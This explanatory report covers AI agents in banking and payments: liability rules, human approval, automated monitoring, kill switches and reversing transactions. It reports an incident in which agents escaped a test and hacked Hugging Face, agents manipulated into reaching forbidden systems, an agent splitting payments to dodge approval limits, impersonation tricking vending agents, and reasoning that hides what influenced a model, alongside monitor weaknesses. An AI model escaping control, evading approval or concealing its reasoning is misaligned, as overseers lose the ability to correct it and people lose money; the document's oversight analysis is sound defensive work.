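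Banks also have money at stake. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could continually move households' cash to wherever it earns most. The Paypers put the non-interest-bearing deposits at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo at $1.6 trillion. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) reported that Charlie Scharf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, called the idea of such an exodus "completely overdone". He pointed out that customers can already move their money online very quickly, but most people don't bother, and an agent would do it for them.

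Some of the banks are also building rival tools. Schwab is introducing an assistant, Charley, and JPMorgan is developing a cash-sweeping service, Smart Cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. Blocking outside agents from payments also keeps customers using the bank's own app.

Security explains why banks don't let agents log in with customers' passwords, but it doesn't fully explain why they limit agents to read-only access, because a bank could let an agent pay up to $100 to a payee the customer has already approved. Bank of America's reason for waiting is that liability is unsettled, which is reasonable. If banks still refuse small, capped payments once the liability rules are clear, or let only their own agents move cash, the commercial explanation will look much stronger.

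### Who bears the loss

In the US, Regulation E limits what consumers lose on most unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. The limit is $50 if they report a stolen password within two business days of discovering the theft. But a transfer generally isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the password to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, the customer is fully liable even if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

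The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, or treat the company that runs it as the person with the password. For an ordinary error, the customer would probably bear the loss either way.

Banks are now writing into their contracts that an agent's instructions count as the customer's own. JPMorgan's version takes effect in January 2027. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under it. So a contract shouldn't change who bears the loss from a transfer that is unauthorised under the Act.

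Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35. Customers who acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent, for example with their password, can lose the full amount. The bank's record that someone used the correct password doesn't necessarily prove consent. The EU's second Payment Services Directive has much the same rules, with a limit of €50.

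No part of these rules was written with AI agents in mind, so the likely results are partly inference:

| What went wrong | US bank account | UK or EU bank account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a poor purchase within its instructions | Customer | Customer |
| The agent has the customer's password and exceeds its instructions | Customer, unless they had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers | Unsettled: the customer didn't agree to this payment, but may have been grossly negligent in sharing the password |
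| Hidden instructions make the agent pay a fraudster | Unsettled: the customer gave the password to the agent, not to the fraudster | Unsettled for the same reason |
| A thief steals the password from the agent's provider | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it promptly | Mostly the bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent |

UK banks must also refund up to £85,000 per claim to many customers who are tricked by fraudsters into making bank transfers. It is unclear whether that protection applies when the fraudster tricks the customer's agent and the customer never sees the fraudster's message.

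For credit cards, US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a customer who gave an agent permission to use the card will struggle to call a poor purchase unauthorised. American Express says that "in the future" it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. ABC Money reported that claims may fail if the instructions used subjective terms such as "best". So a customer who asked for gold sneakers in a men's 9 could have a claim if the agent bought the wrong size, but a customer who asked for the best running shoes probably wouldn't have one if the agent chose badly.

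Regulation E also excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell regulated securities through a broker. If a trading agent buys the wrong shares, the customer has to rely on the contract with the broker and on securities law.

According to The Paypers, US officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is rewriting its open banking rule, which will help decide who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. A court had blocked enforcement of the original rule, so its first compliance date, in April 2026, passed without effect.

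## Human approval and automated monitoring

A signed mandate can prove that a customer let an agent spend up to $200, but a person or another program has to judge whether a particular $199 purchase makes sense. People are slow at this and get tired, so a firm has to decide which actions they review and when.

### When a person gets involved

Suppose a company's agent pays 400 supplier invoices a day, 20 of them for more than $10,000. An employee needs about three minutes to check one properly. The company could use its staff in four ways:

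| Arrangement | What staff do | Staff time per day | Damage before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Check all 400 invoices before the agent pays them | 20 hours | None |
| Approval above a risk threshold | Check the 20 largest before the agent pays them | 1 hour | Bad payments of up to $10,000 each |
| Supervision with power to intervene | Watch payments as they happen and stop any that look wrong | 8 hours | Whatever the agent pays before someone reacts |
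| Review afterwards | Check a random 40 the next day | 2 hours | A full day of bad payments |

In its June 2026 draft guidance, the Financial Stability Board uses "human in the loop" to mean that a person approves every decision, and "human on the loop" to mean that a person steps in periodically or when needed. A firm's claim to keep a human in the loop therefore means little until the firm says which actions a person reviews before the agent takes them. The Board suggests full approval where accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims. Full approval costs too much for most agents. Reviewing the actions of one fairly slow agent could take twenty hours a day, or two and a half full-time jobs, and the Bank of England considers approval of every action unrealistic.

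Requiring human approval only for payments above a threshold, such as $10,000, takes much less reviewer time than requiring it for every payment, but the amount alone is a poor test. A fraudster who knows the threshold can send an invoice for $9,900, and an agent might split a large payment into smaller ones to finish its task. The company should also require approval when the payee is new, when a supplier's bank details have changed, or when the day's payments to one supplier pass a set total.

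Supervision works only if there is time to intervene. If the bank sends each payment immediately, the supervisor can only review it afterwards. The company can fix this by holding payments in a queue for half an hour, with little inconvenience to anyone. A trading agent usually can't wait that long, because the price will have moved.

Later review finds repeated errors more reliably than single ones. If one of the 400 invoices is wrong, a random sample of 40 has a 10% chance of including it. If the agent overpays 20 of them, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one. A daily sample would therefore probably catch overpayment at this rate within a day or two, even if no single payment looks alarming.

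### What the reviewer needs to see

Say one of the 20 large invoices is for $18,400, from a supplier the company has paid every month for years. The agent asks, "Pay this supplier $18,400?" and the reviewer sees a familiar name and a normal amount. But yesterday the agent changed the supplier's account number in the record after reading an e-mail from a thief that announced new bank details.

To catch this, the reviewer needs to see the old and new account numbers, the e-mail, the original purchase order and a note on whether the bank can recall the payment. The company's own systems should supply this information, because the agent treated the e-mail as genuine and would repeat that mistake in any summary it wrote.

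Each approval must apply to one exact payment. Otherwise the agent could change the account number after the reviewer approves the payment. The gateway can prevent this by storing a hash of the payment the reviewer saw and refusing any that doesn't match. Approvals should also expire, because the price of a share purchase approved at 10:00 may have changed by 10:20.

Time also limits human approval. If one employee has to approve all 400 invoices in an eight-hour day, they have 72 seconds for each, less than half the time a proper check takes. The company can hire more reviewers, send them fewer invoices or accept that the approval is a formality.

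The Financial Stability Board considers oversight meaningful only when people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Information and time give them the ability. They lack the authority if they need a manager's permission to say no, and they lack the incentive if their bonus depends on how many invoices they clear.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

In Citigroup's trading error of 2 May 2022, a warning was too easy to ignore. A human trader, not an AI agent, made the mistake. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, described it in final notices in 2024.

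The trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,650, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion.

Citigroup's hard limits blocked $255 billion of the basket, but the bank had none that would reject the whole basket. The other $189 billion, still more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, went to an order-splitting algorithm.

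The trader received a pop-up containing 711 warnings and could dismiss them all without scrolling down to read them. Reading them at one second each would have taken nearly 12 minutes.

The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million. They also found that its real-time monitoring was ineffective and that staff took too long to escalate alerts about the trades.

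A $1 billion limit on the value of any basket would have blocked Citigroup's order. A single warning that showed only the basket's $444 billion value might also have worked, because any trader would know that figure was absurd. An agent that asks an employee to approve 400 invoices with one click has the same weakness as Citigroup's pop-up.

### How well people catch agents' mistakes

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much participants could take part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stayed involved while the agent carried it out. But people too easily trusted plans that only looked plausible.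 Approving a plan at the start is therefore a weak check, though a tempting one because it takes only one click. The participants weren't professional reviewers and had no money at risk, so a bank's payments staff might do better.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of the permission requests made by its programming agent. The approval rate alone can't show whether users are approving requests without reading them or whether most of the requests are fine.

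In its draft, the Financial Stability Board tells firms to investigate when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. A firm could, for example, slip ten fake invoices with altered bank details into the queue each month and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff examine.

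Research on baggage screening also suggests that reviewers miss a larger share of an agent's errors as those errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When 1% of the images did, they missed 30%. Reviewing payments is a different task, but the same thing probably happens, because someone who has approved 500 good payments in a row expects the next one to be good. Planted errors help with this too, since they make errors more common.

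### How automated monitoring works

When people can't watch everything an agent does, software has to do the initial monitoring. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or refers the matter to a person. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft co-wrote the paper. The paper recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches every kind of failure.

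Monitoring needs a reliable log. The Financial Stability Board suggests recording which tools and data an agent used, its reasoning at each decision, the outcome and the agent's own view of whether it had succeeded. The gateway and other systems the agent uses should record its actions, since an agent that misreads a confirmation would also log it wrongly. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a hash of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the firm should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

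A monitor can then compare the log with what the agent normally does. The invoice agent reads invoices, purchase orders and supplier records. If it opens the payroll database, the monitor should raise an alert even if no money has moved. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports a case study in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Attempts like these are fairly easy to spot because they fall far outside the agent's job. A payment to the wrong supplier is harder to spot because it resembles the payments the agent routinely makes.

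An agent's normal behaviour also changes. A new model or tool may lead the agent to work differently without doing anything wrong, and the monitor will then raise many false alarms until someone updates the baseline it uses for comparison. If the baseline updates automatically, a fault that develops slowly can become part of it.

A second AI model can review actions that are hard to describe in rules. It receives the principal's request and the agent's proposed action, and judges whether they match. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user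 wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The tests used programming tasks, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

Finally, an escalation rule should specify who receives an alert, how long they have to respond, who is alerted next, and what the agent may do in the meantime. For the invoice agent, the payment could stay on hold while the alert goes to the employee on duty and then, after 15 minutes without an answer, to a manager. If the payment goes through when nobody answers, the alert won't protect the company on nights and weekends, when an agent is most likely to be working alone.

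Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose a bank's agents carry out a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would, on average, flag about 10,000 harmless actions a day along with 9.5 harmful ones.

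- Real alerts: 10 × 95% = 9.5
- False alerts: 999,990 × 1% ≈ 10,000
- All alerts: about 10,009

About one alert in 1,050 is real. Reviewing the alerts at one minute each takes 167 hours, which would keep 21 employees busy for eight hours without a break. If those employees miss 30% of the real alerts, as people did in the luggage experiment, the bank catches fewer than seven of the ten harmful actions.

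Making the monitor more sensitive hardly helps, since even one that caught every harmful action would add only one real alert every two days. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 1%, daily alerts fall to about 1,010 and review time to 17 hours. At the 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic measured, the bank would still get about 4,000 alerts a day.

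The bank can also stop treating all actions alike. Partnership on AI uses three criteria to decide how much monitoring an agent needs:

- **Stakes** are how serious a failure could be. Handling sensitive financial data is high-stakes, while scheduling a meeting is low-stakes.
- **Reversibility** is how easily someone can undo the action. Deleting records is irreversible, and so is sending a message. Actions in a test environment are reversible.
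- **Affordances** are what the agent is able to do. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers past sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed sequence with a few set tools.

The third criterion mostly describes the agent as a whole, so the bank can sort individual actions by the first two. It needs finer distinctions than those in Partnership on AI's examples, where starting any financial transaction counts as irreversible. By that standard, a $12 payment to a regular supplier would be in the same group as a $2 million transfer to a stranger.

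Suppose the bank puts 1% of actions in a high-risk group, including large transfers, payments to new payees and changes to bank details. Eight of the ten harmful actions are in this group. The bank leaves the monitor unchanged for this group but raises its alert threshold for everything else, where it then catches half of the remaining harmful actions and flags only one harmless action in 10,000.

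| Group | Actions | Harmful | Real alerts | All alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 10,009 | 167 hours |
| High-risk | 10,000 | 8 | 7.6 | 108 | 1.8 hours |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 2 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.7 hours |

Sorting cuts review time from 167 hours to about three and a half, and one alert in 24 is now real. The bank misses more harmful actions, 1.4 a day instead of 0.5, but the additional ones cause small losses. If a harmful action costs $50,000 in the high-risk group and $50 elsewhere, missed actions cost about $20,005 a day without sorting and $20,050 with it.

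The bank can put some of the saved time into the high-risk group. If it accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless actions there and so catches 99% of the harmful ones, the whole system takes about ten hours of review a day, a sixteenth of the original work. Missed actions then cost about $4,050, a fifth of the original loss.

The figures are invented, and the result depends on sorting actions accurately by risk. If five of the harmful actions were in the large group instead of two, the monitor would miss half of them. If those five were also large payments, the bank would be worse off than before. Fraudsters will try to make their payments look routine, so staff should still check a random sample of low-risk actions.

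### What monitors miss

The 95% in the example is also optimistic, because a firm can measure it only on failures it already knows about. The Financial Stability Board notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and that these errors can be very difficult to detect in real time. Each step may look reasonable by itself.

A serious failure of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* lists it among the incidents that have worried policymakers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical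 Report* (2026). OpenAI is one of the best-equipped AI developers in the world, and most banks would have fewer people able to read the logs of such an attack.

A monitor can't fully rely on an agent's stated reasoning, because models don't always write down what influenced them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a plan such as "I'll split this payment to avoid the approval limit" is easy to catch when it appears there. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave models test questions along with hints about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date.

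More encouraging evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), which tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as thinking through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. A model that can't easily control its written reasoning would probably find it hard to hide a plan there. But it could still leave something out unintentionally, as the models in the hint tests did. Suspicious reasoning is therefore good cause for an alert, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the action is safe. The firm should log the reasoning and keep checking the actions.

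### The Financial Stability Board's final guidance

The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026, four months after the draft. CNA reports that the board strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest and the particular risks that agents pose.

| Subject | Draft of 10 June 2026 | Final guidance of 15 October 2026 |
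|---|---|---|
| When an agent needs approval | At suitable checkpoints, such as before high-risk actions; approval by one or two people for payments above a certain value | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask |
| High-risk uses | Oversight that fits the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use | More intensive human oversight is critical |
| How to think about agents | As their number grows, adapt personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways |

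The draft already proposed approval above a set value, so the change to approval is smaller than it first appears. But clear triggers require a firm to decide which actions need a person's approval before an agent starts work, and an auditor can later check whether the agent asked for it. The draft's phrase "appropriate checkpoints" left more room to argue, after something had gone wrong, about which actions needed approval.

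DIGIT points out that the guidance is voluntary and that firms can adapt it to their size and risks. A bank could set its trigger at $10 million and still say it has a trigger. To prevent this, national regulators would have to turn the guidance into rules or ask firms to justify their thresholds.

The withdrawn comparison with employees was partly sound. Each agent should have its own identity, limited access and someone responsible for its work, as a new employee would. But a year of good work is a much less reliable guide to an agent's future performance than to an employee's. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final guidance as warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts".

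This matters for anyone who relaxes approval as an agent builds a good record. After a year without mistakes, the company in the first example might let its agent pay invoices of up to $25,000 without approval. If it then gives the agent a new model or access to a second bank account, it should go back to the $10,000 limit until it has tested the agent again.

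## Stopping an agent and reversing what it did

An alert helps only if someone can then stop the agent. Switching off the computer it runs on may not be enough, because the exchange still holds its orders and the bank still holds its scheduled payments.

### What a kill switch has to do

Suppose a trading agent has 40 open orders when its monitor detects that it is buying far too much. The firm's kill switch should take five steps:

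1. **Block new actions.** The gateway refuses every further order from the agent. If the firm cancelled the open orders first, the agent might simply send them again.
2. **Cancel open orders.** A separate program asks the exchange to cancel all 40. Some may trade before the cancellations arrive, so the program then checks the exchange's records to find out what the firm owns.
3. **Revoke credentials.** The firm withdraws the agent's passwords, keys and payment tokens. The cancelling program needs its own login, or this step could lock it out while orders are still open.
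4. **Stop whatever the agent started.** This can include scheduled tasks, rented servers and other agents. The firm should pause these processes before ending them, because ending a process can erase its working memory.
5. **Preserve the record.** The firm copies the logs and the working memory to a place the agent can't reach. Engineers need them to find the fault, and other staff need them to see which tasks the agent had finished.

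The fourth step gets harder when agents deal with other companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that controls then move progressively beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed the agent. If a firm's agent has asked a supplier's agent to order parts, the firm can withdraw the request, but it can't switch off the supplier's agent.

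EU law deals mainly with the second step. Under the European Commission's RTS 6, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm could stop one faulty agent only by stopping all of them. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that the firm doesn't need a single button or piece of software, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

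Exchanges provide a second way to cancel. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry body FIA, recommends that exchanges let firms view and cancel orders through a channel separate from the trading connection. Some exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, which tries to cancel a firm's orders when its connection drops. After a major network failure at the firm, this may be the only automatic way to remove them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, requires exchanges to cancel a member's orders on request if the member cannot do so for technical reasons. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) says that message limits should never cause a cancellation to be rejected.

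RTS 6 requires firms to test their kill switches every year, away from live trading, with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. There is little public evidence of how well these switches work. In *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), the CFTC judged that US futures exchanges were addressing most of the risks of electronic trading, and listed kill switches among the tools in use. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined but reported nothing about their kill switches. At some firms, the list of algorithms didn't name the people approved to operate each one, which would slow the response in an emergency. A useful drill would be to give a test agent several hundred open orders, trigger the switch without warning, and time how long the exchange's records take to show no open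 orders.

### When stopping leaves the firm exposed

Suppose an agent expects shares in Bank A to do better than shares in Bank B. It plans to buy $200,000 of A and sell short $200,000 of B, so that a fall in all bank shares would cost it nothing overall. It has bought the full $200,000 of A but sold short only $50,000 of B when the kill switch cancels the remaining orders.

The firm now has $150,000 of A with nothing to offset it. If both shares fall 8% by the next morning, it loses $16,000 on A and gains $4,000 on B, a net loss of $12,000 on a trade that would have broken even if completed.

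The firm could freeze the position, reduce it or hand it over to a trader. The table assumes that selling shares costs 0.2% of their value and that prices fall 1% in the first 20 minutes and eventually 8% in total.

| Response | What happens | Cost if shares fall | Cost if prices don't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Nobody trades until morning | $12,000 | $0 |
| Reduce | A program sells $150,000 of A at once | $300 | $300 |
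| Hand over | A trader makes the same sale after 20 minutes | About $1,800 | $300 |

Reducing the position looks best here because the firm knows exactly what it owns. If the agent failed because its record of the position was wrong, a program that relies on the same record to sell could make things worse, so freezing would be better until someone has checked the position with the broker. The program should also sell slowly enough not to push the price down, as the forced sales did in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. Handing over to the trader works only if the trader is available and can see what the agent was trying to do.

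FIA notes that a kill switch may allow orders that reduce risk while blocking those that increase it. The gateway needs data on the firm's whole position to distinguish between them. Buying back the $50,000 of B would shrink the firm's holdings but raise its exposure to bank shares from $150,000 to $200,000. Selling more of B would increase the holdings but reduce that exposure.

### Safe states for different kinds of work

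What it takes to stop losses growing, and so reach a safe state, depends on what the agent was doing:

| Work | What can still cause losses | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Positions whose value moves with the market | No open orders, exposure within a limit the firm will accept overnight, and a named person in charge of what remains |
| Shopping | Unfinished checkouts, subscriptions and duplicate orders | No usable payment tokens, no renewals the customer doesn't want, and a list of what is on its way |
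| Back-office work | Half-finished batches and missed deadlines | Every task either complete or not started, and a person assigned to anything urgent |

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down a trading algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. The firm must also have alternative arrangements for managing the orders and positions left behind.

Stopping a back-office agent partway through a task can cause problems even though market prices don't affect its work. Suppose a company stops its payroll agent after it has paid 300 of 500 employees. If nobody knows which 300, the company must either delay the remaining wages or risk paying some people twice. The company can avoid this by giving each payment a unique reference, provided the payment system rejects any reference it has already processed. Staff can then rerun the whole batch with the same references, and only the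 200 unpaid employees will receive money.

### Who can stop an agent

FIA suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk should be able to operate a firm's kill switch. If a broker stops a customer's trading, the customer shouldn't be able to override the stop. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have access to the switch or be in constant contact with someone who does. A small business needs at least two people who can stop its agent, since one will sometimes be on holiday. The agent should never be able to lift the stop.

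A program can trigger the switch much faster than a person can. The agent in the first example lost $1,000 a second, so stopping it after 5 seconds instead of 60 saves $55,000. If each false stop costs $3,000 in missed trades and unwinding, the automatic trigger saves money as long as it causes no more than 18 false stops for each real one. For an agent that pays invoices, a false stop may only delay payments by an hour, so its trigger can be far more sensitive.

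FIA, by contrast, describes the kill switch as a last resort that depends on a qualitative decision, and says it may be redundant where adequate pre-trade controls exist at every level. This seems too optimistic for AI agents, which can do a lot of harm even when every order stays within its limits. Automatic triggers are most useful for things a program can measure, such as holdings above the limit, a stream of duplicate orders or a log that has stopped recording. People should still be able to stop an agent because its behaviour looks wrong, even if they can't yet explain why.

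A partial stop reduces an agent's permissions. If a monitor suspects that someone has tampered with a supplier's bank details, the company could block the invoice agent from changing supplier records or paying new accounts while letting it continue to pay regular suppliers. A false alarm then disrupts less of the agent's work, so the company can act on weaker evidence.

NexusFi, a website for traders, describes shutting down a trading system in stages. When losses exceed 40% of the daily limit, the system alerts the trader and may halve its positions. After a more serious breach, it cancels all open orders and takes no new trades, but keeps its existing positions with protective stops. The last stage is a full stop. The website offers no evidence that these thresholds work, though grading the response is sensible.

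When an attacker may control an agent, the firm should stop it completely rather than partially, because an agent that can only read files can still leak them.

### What can be undone

Once the agent has stopped, the firm or customer can try to reverse what it did. How much they can recover depends mainly on the kind of transaction:

| Transaction | Who can reverse it | Usual conditions |
|---|---|---|
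| Share trade on a US exchange | The exchange | The price was clearly wrong, and someone asked for a review within 30 minutes |
| US credit card purchase | The card issuer | The customer disputes a billing error within 60 days of the statement |
| US batch bank transfer (ACH) | The sender, through its bank | Wrong amount, wrong recipient or duplicate, within five banking days |
| Wire or instant transfer | The recipient | The recipient agrees to return the money |
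| Blockchain transfer | The recipient | The recipient sends it back |

Exchanges cancel trades only at extreme prices. For a share worth up to $25, US exchanges have traditionally considered a trade "clearly erroneous" only if its price was at least 10% away from the market price. The agent in the first example overpaid by 50 cents, or 2.5%, for a $20 share, so its trades would have stood. Since 2022, US exchanges have also stopped reviewing most trades made during normal hours, because price bands now block the most extreme prices in advance. Even after Knight Capital's error, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks.

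This strictness protects the other side of the trade. Someone who sold shares to the agent may have hedged that sale with another trade. If the exchange cancels the sale, the seller is left exposed to the risk of the hedging trade, through no fault of their own. FIA warns that cancelled trades affect the other side's risk management in this way. Under RTS 7, EU exchanges must be able to cancel trades when their own systems malfunction, but that doesn't help a firm whose agent made the mistake.

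Card disputes work well if the shop never delivered the goods or sent something different from what it described. They work less well if the agent chose badly, because the dispute then depends on proof of what the consumer authorised (Wagner and Mushahwar, *Who Said ‘Buy’?*). The bank often lacks that proof because it may see only what the agent spent (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Returning the goods is usually easier. Customers in the UK and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, while customers in the US generally depend on the shop's policy.

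Wires and instant transfers are normally final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse or may already have spent it. In 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Some of them kept about $500 million, and Citibank took two years to win a court ruling that they had to return it. The sender's bank may not cover the loss either. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Citi and Wells Fargo hold customers responsible for their agents' mistakes.

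Nobody can recall a confirmed transfer on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin or Solana. The issuers of some digital currencies can freeze their coins, but otherwise the sender must rely on the recipient to return the money.

### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave an experimental agent called Lobstar Wilde a Solana wallet holding $50,000 and asked it to turn the money into $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply.

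A few days later, a user on the social network X asked the agent for about $300 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send roughly that amount in its own tokens but sent all of them, about 53 million. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000.

Accounts of the loss differ. SolanaFloor put the tokens' value at $441,000 when the agent sent them. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютный ИИ-агент по ошибке подарил попрошайке $442 000 вместо $350*, a Ukrainian news report, put it at about $250,000 and said it reached $442,000 only at a later peak. The lower figure fits the agent's post, which mentioned a quarter of a million dollars. Selling so many tokens at once made the price collapse, so neither amount was available in cash. The $40,000 is probably closer to what the tokens could have fetched that day.

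There is no report that Pash recovered anything from the recipient. The wallet's balance rose above $300,000 within days because the publicity attracted traders and the agent earned fees on their trades. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier can't expect new income like this to offset the loss.

Pash traced the error to a restart. An earlier session had crashed before the agent could save its memory. After the restart, the agent still had its long-term notes but no record that it already owned a large stock of tokens. It bought a few tokens to give away, found 52 million in the wallet, treated them all as newly bought and sent everything. Blockchain records confirm the transfer but not this explanation. If Pash is right, the case shows why a firm should preserve an agent's memory when the agent stops, and compare that memory with the actual balance before the agent acts again. A $500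 cap on each transfer would have prevented the loss whatever the cause.

### Buying time and spreading the loss

A principal can delay payments that can't be reversed. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had held every transfer above $1,000 for a day, Pash could have cancelled this one. The people waiting for their money bear most of the cost. If a company delays $5 million of payments by one day and its suppliers borrow at 5% a year, the delay costs them about $685. A principal can't use the gap before a share trade settles to cancel the trade, because both sides are bound as soon as they trade.

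Escrow adds a third party that holds the money until both sides have met agreed conditions. An agent might pay $2,000 into escrow for a laptop, and the customer would have three days after delivery to inspect it. A 2% escrow fee would cost $40, and the seller would wait longer for payment. Escrow protects well against a seller who never ships the laptop. It protects against the agent's own mistakes only if the terms allow a return and a person does the inspection, since an agent that ordered the wrong model would probably also confirm that the right one had arrived.

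Insurance spreads the loss among many customers but doesn't recover the money. Suppose a company's agent spends $10 million a year and loses an average of 0.1% of it, or $10,000, to errors. An insurer that adds 50% for its costs and profit would charge $15,000. The company pays more than its average loss for protection against a very bad year. It also bears the losses below the policy's excess, which may include most small overpayments.

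Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate that 0.1%, so early policies are likely to be expensive or full of exclusions. By late October 2026, Chargebacks911, a company that handles card disputes, had launched indemnification for purchases by AI agents, according to a headline published alongside Pincovski's *ADVANCE.AI earns PAD Level 3 certification* (2026). Wagner and Mushahwar advise companies to review their insurance before an incident and to check that their contracts give them access to the agent's logs. An insurer will probably want those logs before it pays, and engineers will probably want them when repairing the agent.

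## Repairing an agent after a failure

After a firm stops its agent and recovers its money, engineers still have to find the fault that caused the loss, remove it and check that the repair hasn't broken something else.

### Five-dollar MacBooks

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by letting them run small businesses, had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025. Agents chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), some customers created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. A person had to complete each purchase, and no order went through.

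Engineers start repairing a fault like this by reproducing the failure. They give the saved conversation to a copy of the agent that can't spend money or contact anyone. The copy needs the same model version, instructions and notes, and the same information from its tools. If the log shows the chat as staff see it, the copy will get photos and account details the original agent never had, and the failure may not recur.

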